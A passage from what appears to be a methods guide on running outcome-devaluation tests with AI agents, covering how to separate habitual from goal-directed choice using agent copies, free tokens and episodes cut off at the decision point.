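An agent that avoids A in both tests may simply prefer B, so the experimenter should check that it avoids B in the branch where blue tokens lost their value.

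If the agent starts to avoid A only later in the rewarded test, the experimenter can help separate the explanations by giving some copies a free, worthless red token just before their first choice, without letting them perform A. An agent that had forgotten the devaluation, or treated it as applying only to the earlier phase, should now avoid A. A simple model-free agent would still choose A half the time, because the free token does not change *Q*(A).

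If the agent never avoids A, the experimenter first needs to know whether it still values red tokens, and can test this by offering free ones to other copies. The agent also may not learn from rewards in this format at all. Kwon and colleagues found that changing the scores in a language model's record often made little difference, even when they prompted the model to reason about them. To check, the experimenter could run a simpler task in which A has always earned 0 and B has always earned 1. If the agent does not come to prefer B there, we can learn little from its persistence with A in the rewarded test.

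An agent that avoids A at first but later returns to it may be checking whether red tokens are still worthless. If so, it should choose A only occasionally. If it keeps choosing A as often as B, its first choice may have depended on a recent statement whose influence has since faded, or red tokens may still have some value to it.

Copies also make it easier to check what the agent knows. *The evaluation of devaluation* asked people before the devaluation which outcome each picture signalled, and excluded the 16 of 123 who failed. In the shock experiment from *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, people answered similar questions after the test and rated how confident they were that the disconnected wrist was safe. Asking before the test can remind people of what they need to know, and taking the test can affect the answers they give afterwards. With an AI agent, the experimenter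 can avoid both problems by questioning copies that never take the test.

### Actions that take many steps

A single choice is harder to define when an action takes many steps, because the agent may receive feedback before it reaches the outcome. Suppose that A means walking to a machine that gives red tokens, and B means walking to one that gives blue tokens:

1. The agent leaves its room.
2. It reaches a fork in the corridor.
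3. It turns left for A or right for B.
4. It sees a red or a blue door.
5. It sees a sign showing what the tokens are worth today.
6. It uses the machine and receives a token.

The experimenter should record the turn in step 3 and end the episode before the agent sees the door. The first two steps are the same for both actions, so they reveal no preference. If the episode continued to step 6, a habitual agent could turn left, read on the sign that red tokens were worth nothing, and go back to the blue machine. An experimenter who recorded only which machine it used would mistake this for goal-directed choice.

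Ending the episode after step 4 would make a slightly different test. The red door looks the same as it did in training, so it gives no new information about value, but it may remind the agent which tokens lie ahead. An agent that turns back at the door has used earlier knowledge with the help of a reminder, so the experimenter should report this separately from the turn at the fork.

The same rule applies to language-model agents. Liu and colleagues excluded recorded steps that suited both the old task and the new one. They also noted that, in the online shop, a model could correct a wrong colour until it bought the product. Clicking on the wrong colour is therefore evidence about the model's first response, but not about whether it would have completed the wrong purchase. To study the purchase, the experimenter would have to let the branch continue and make sure that the pages in between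 gave no new information about the value of either product.

Some agents will first look up what the tokens are worth. The experimenter should end the branch there, before the result reveals the devaluation, and count the lookup as a separate response, since the agent has chosen neither A nor B.
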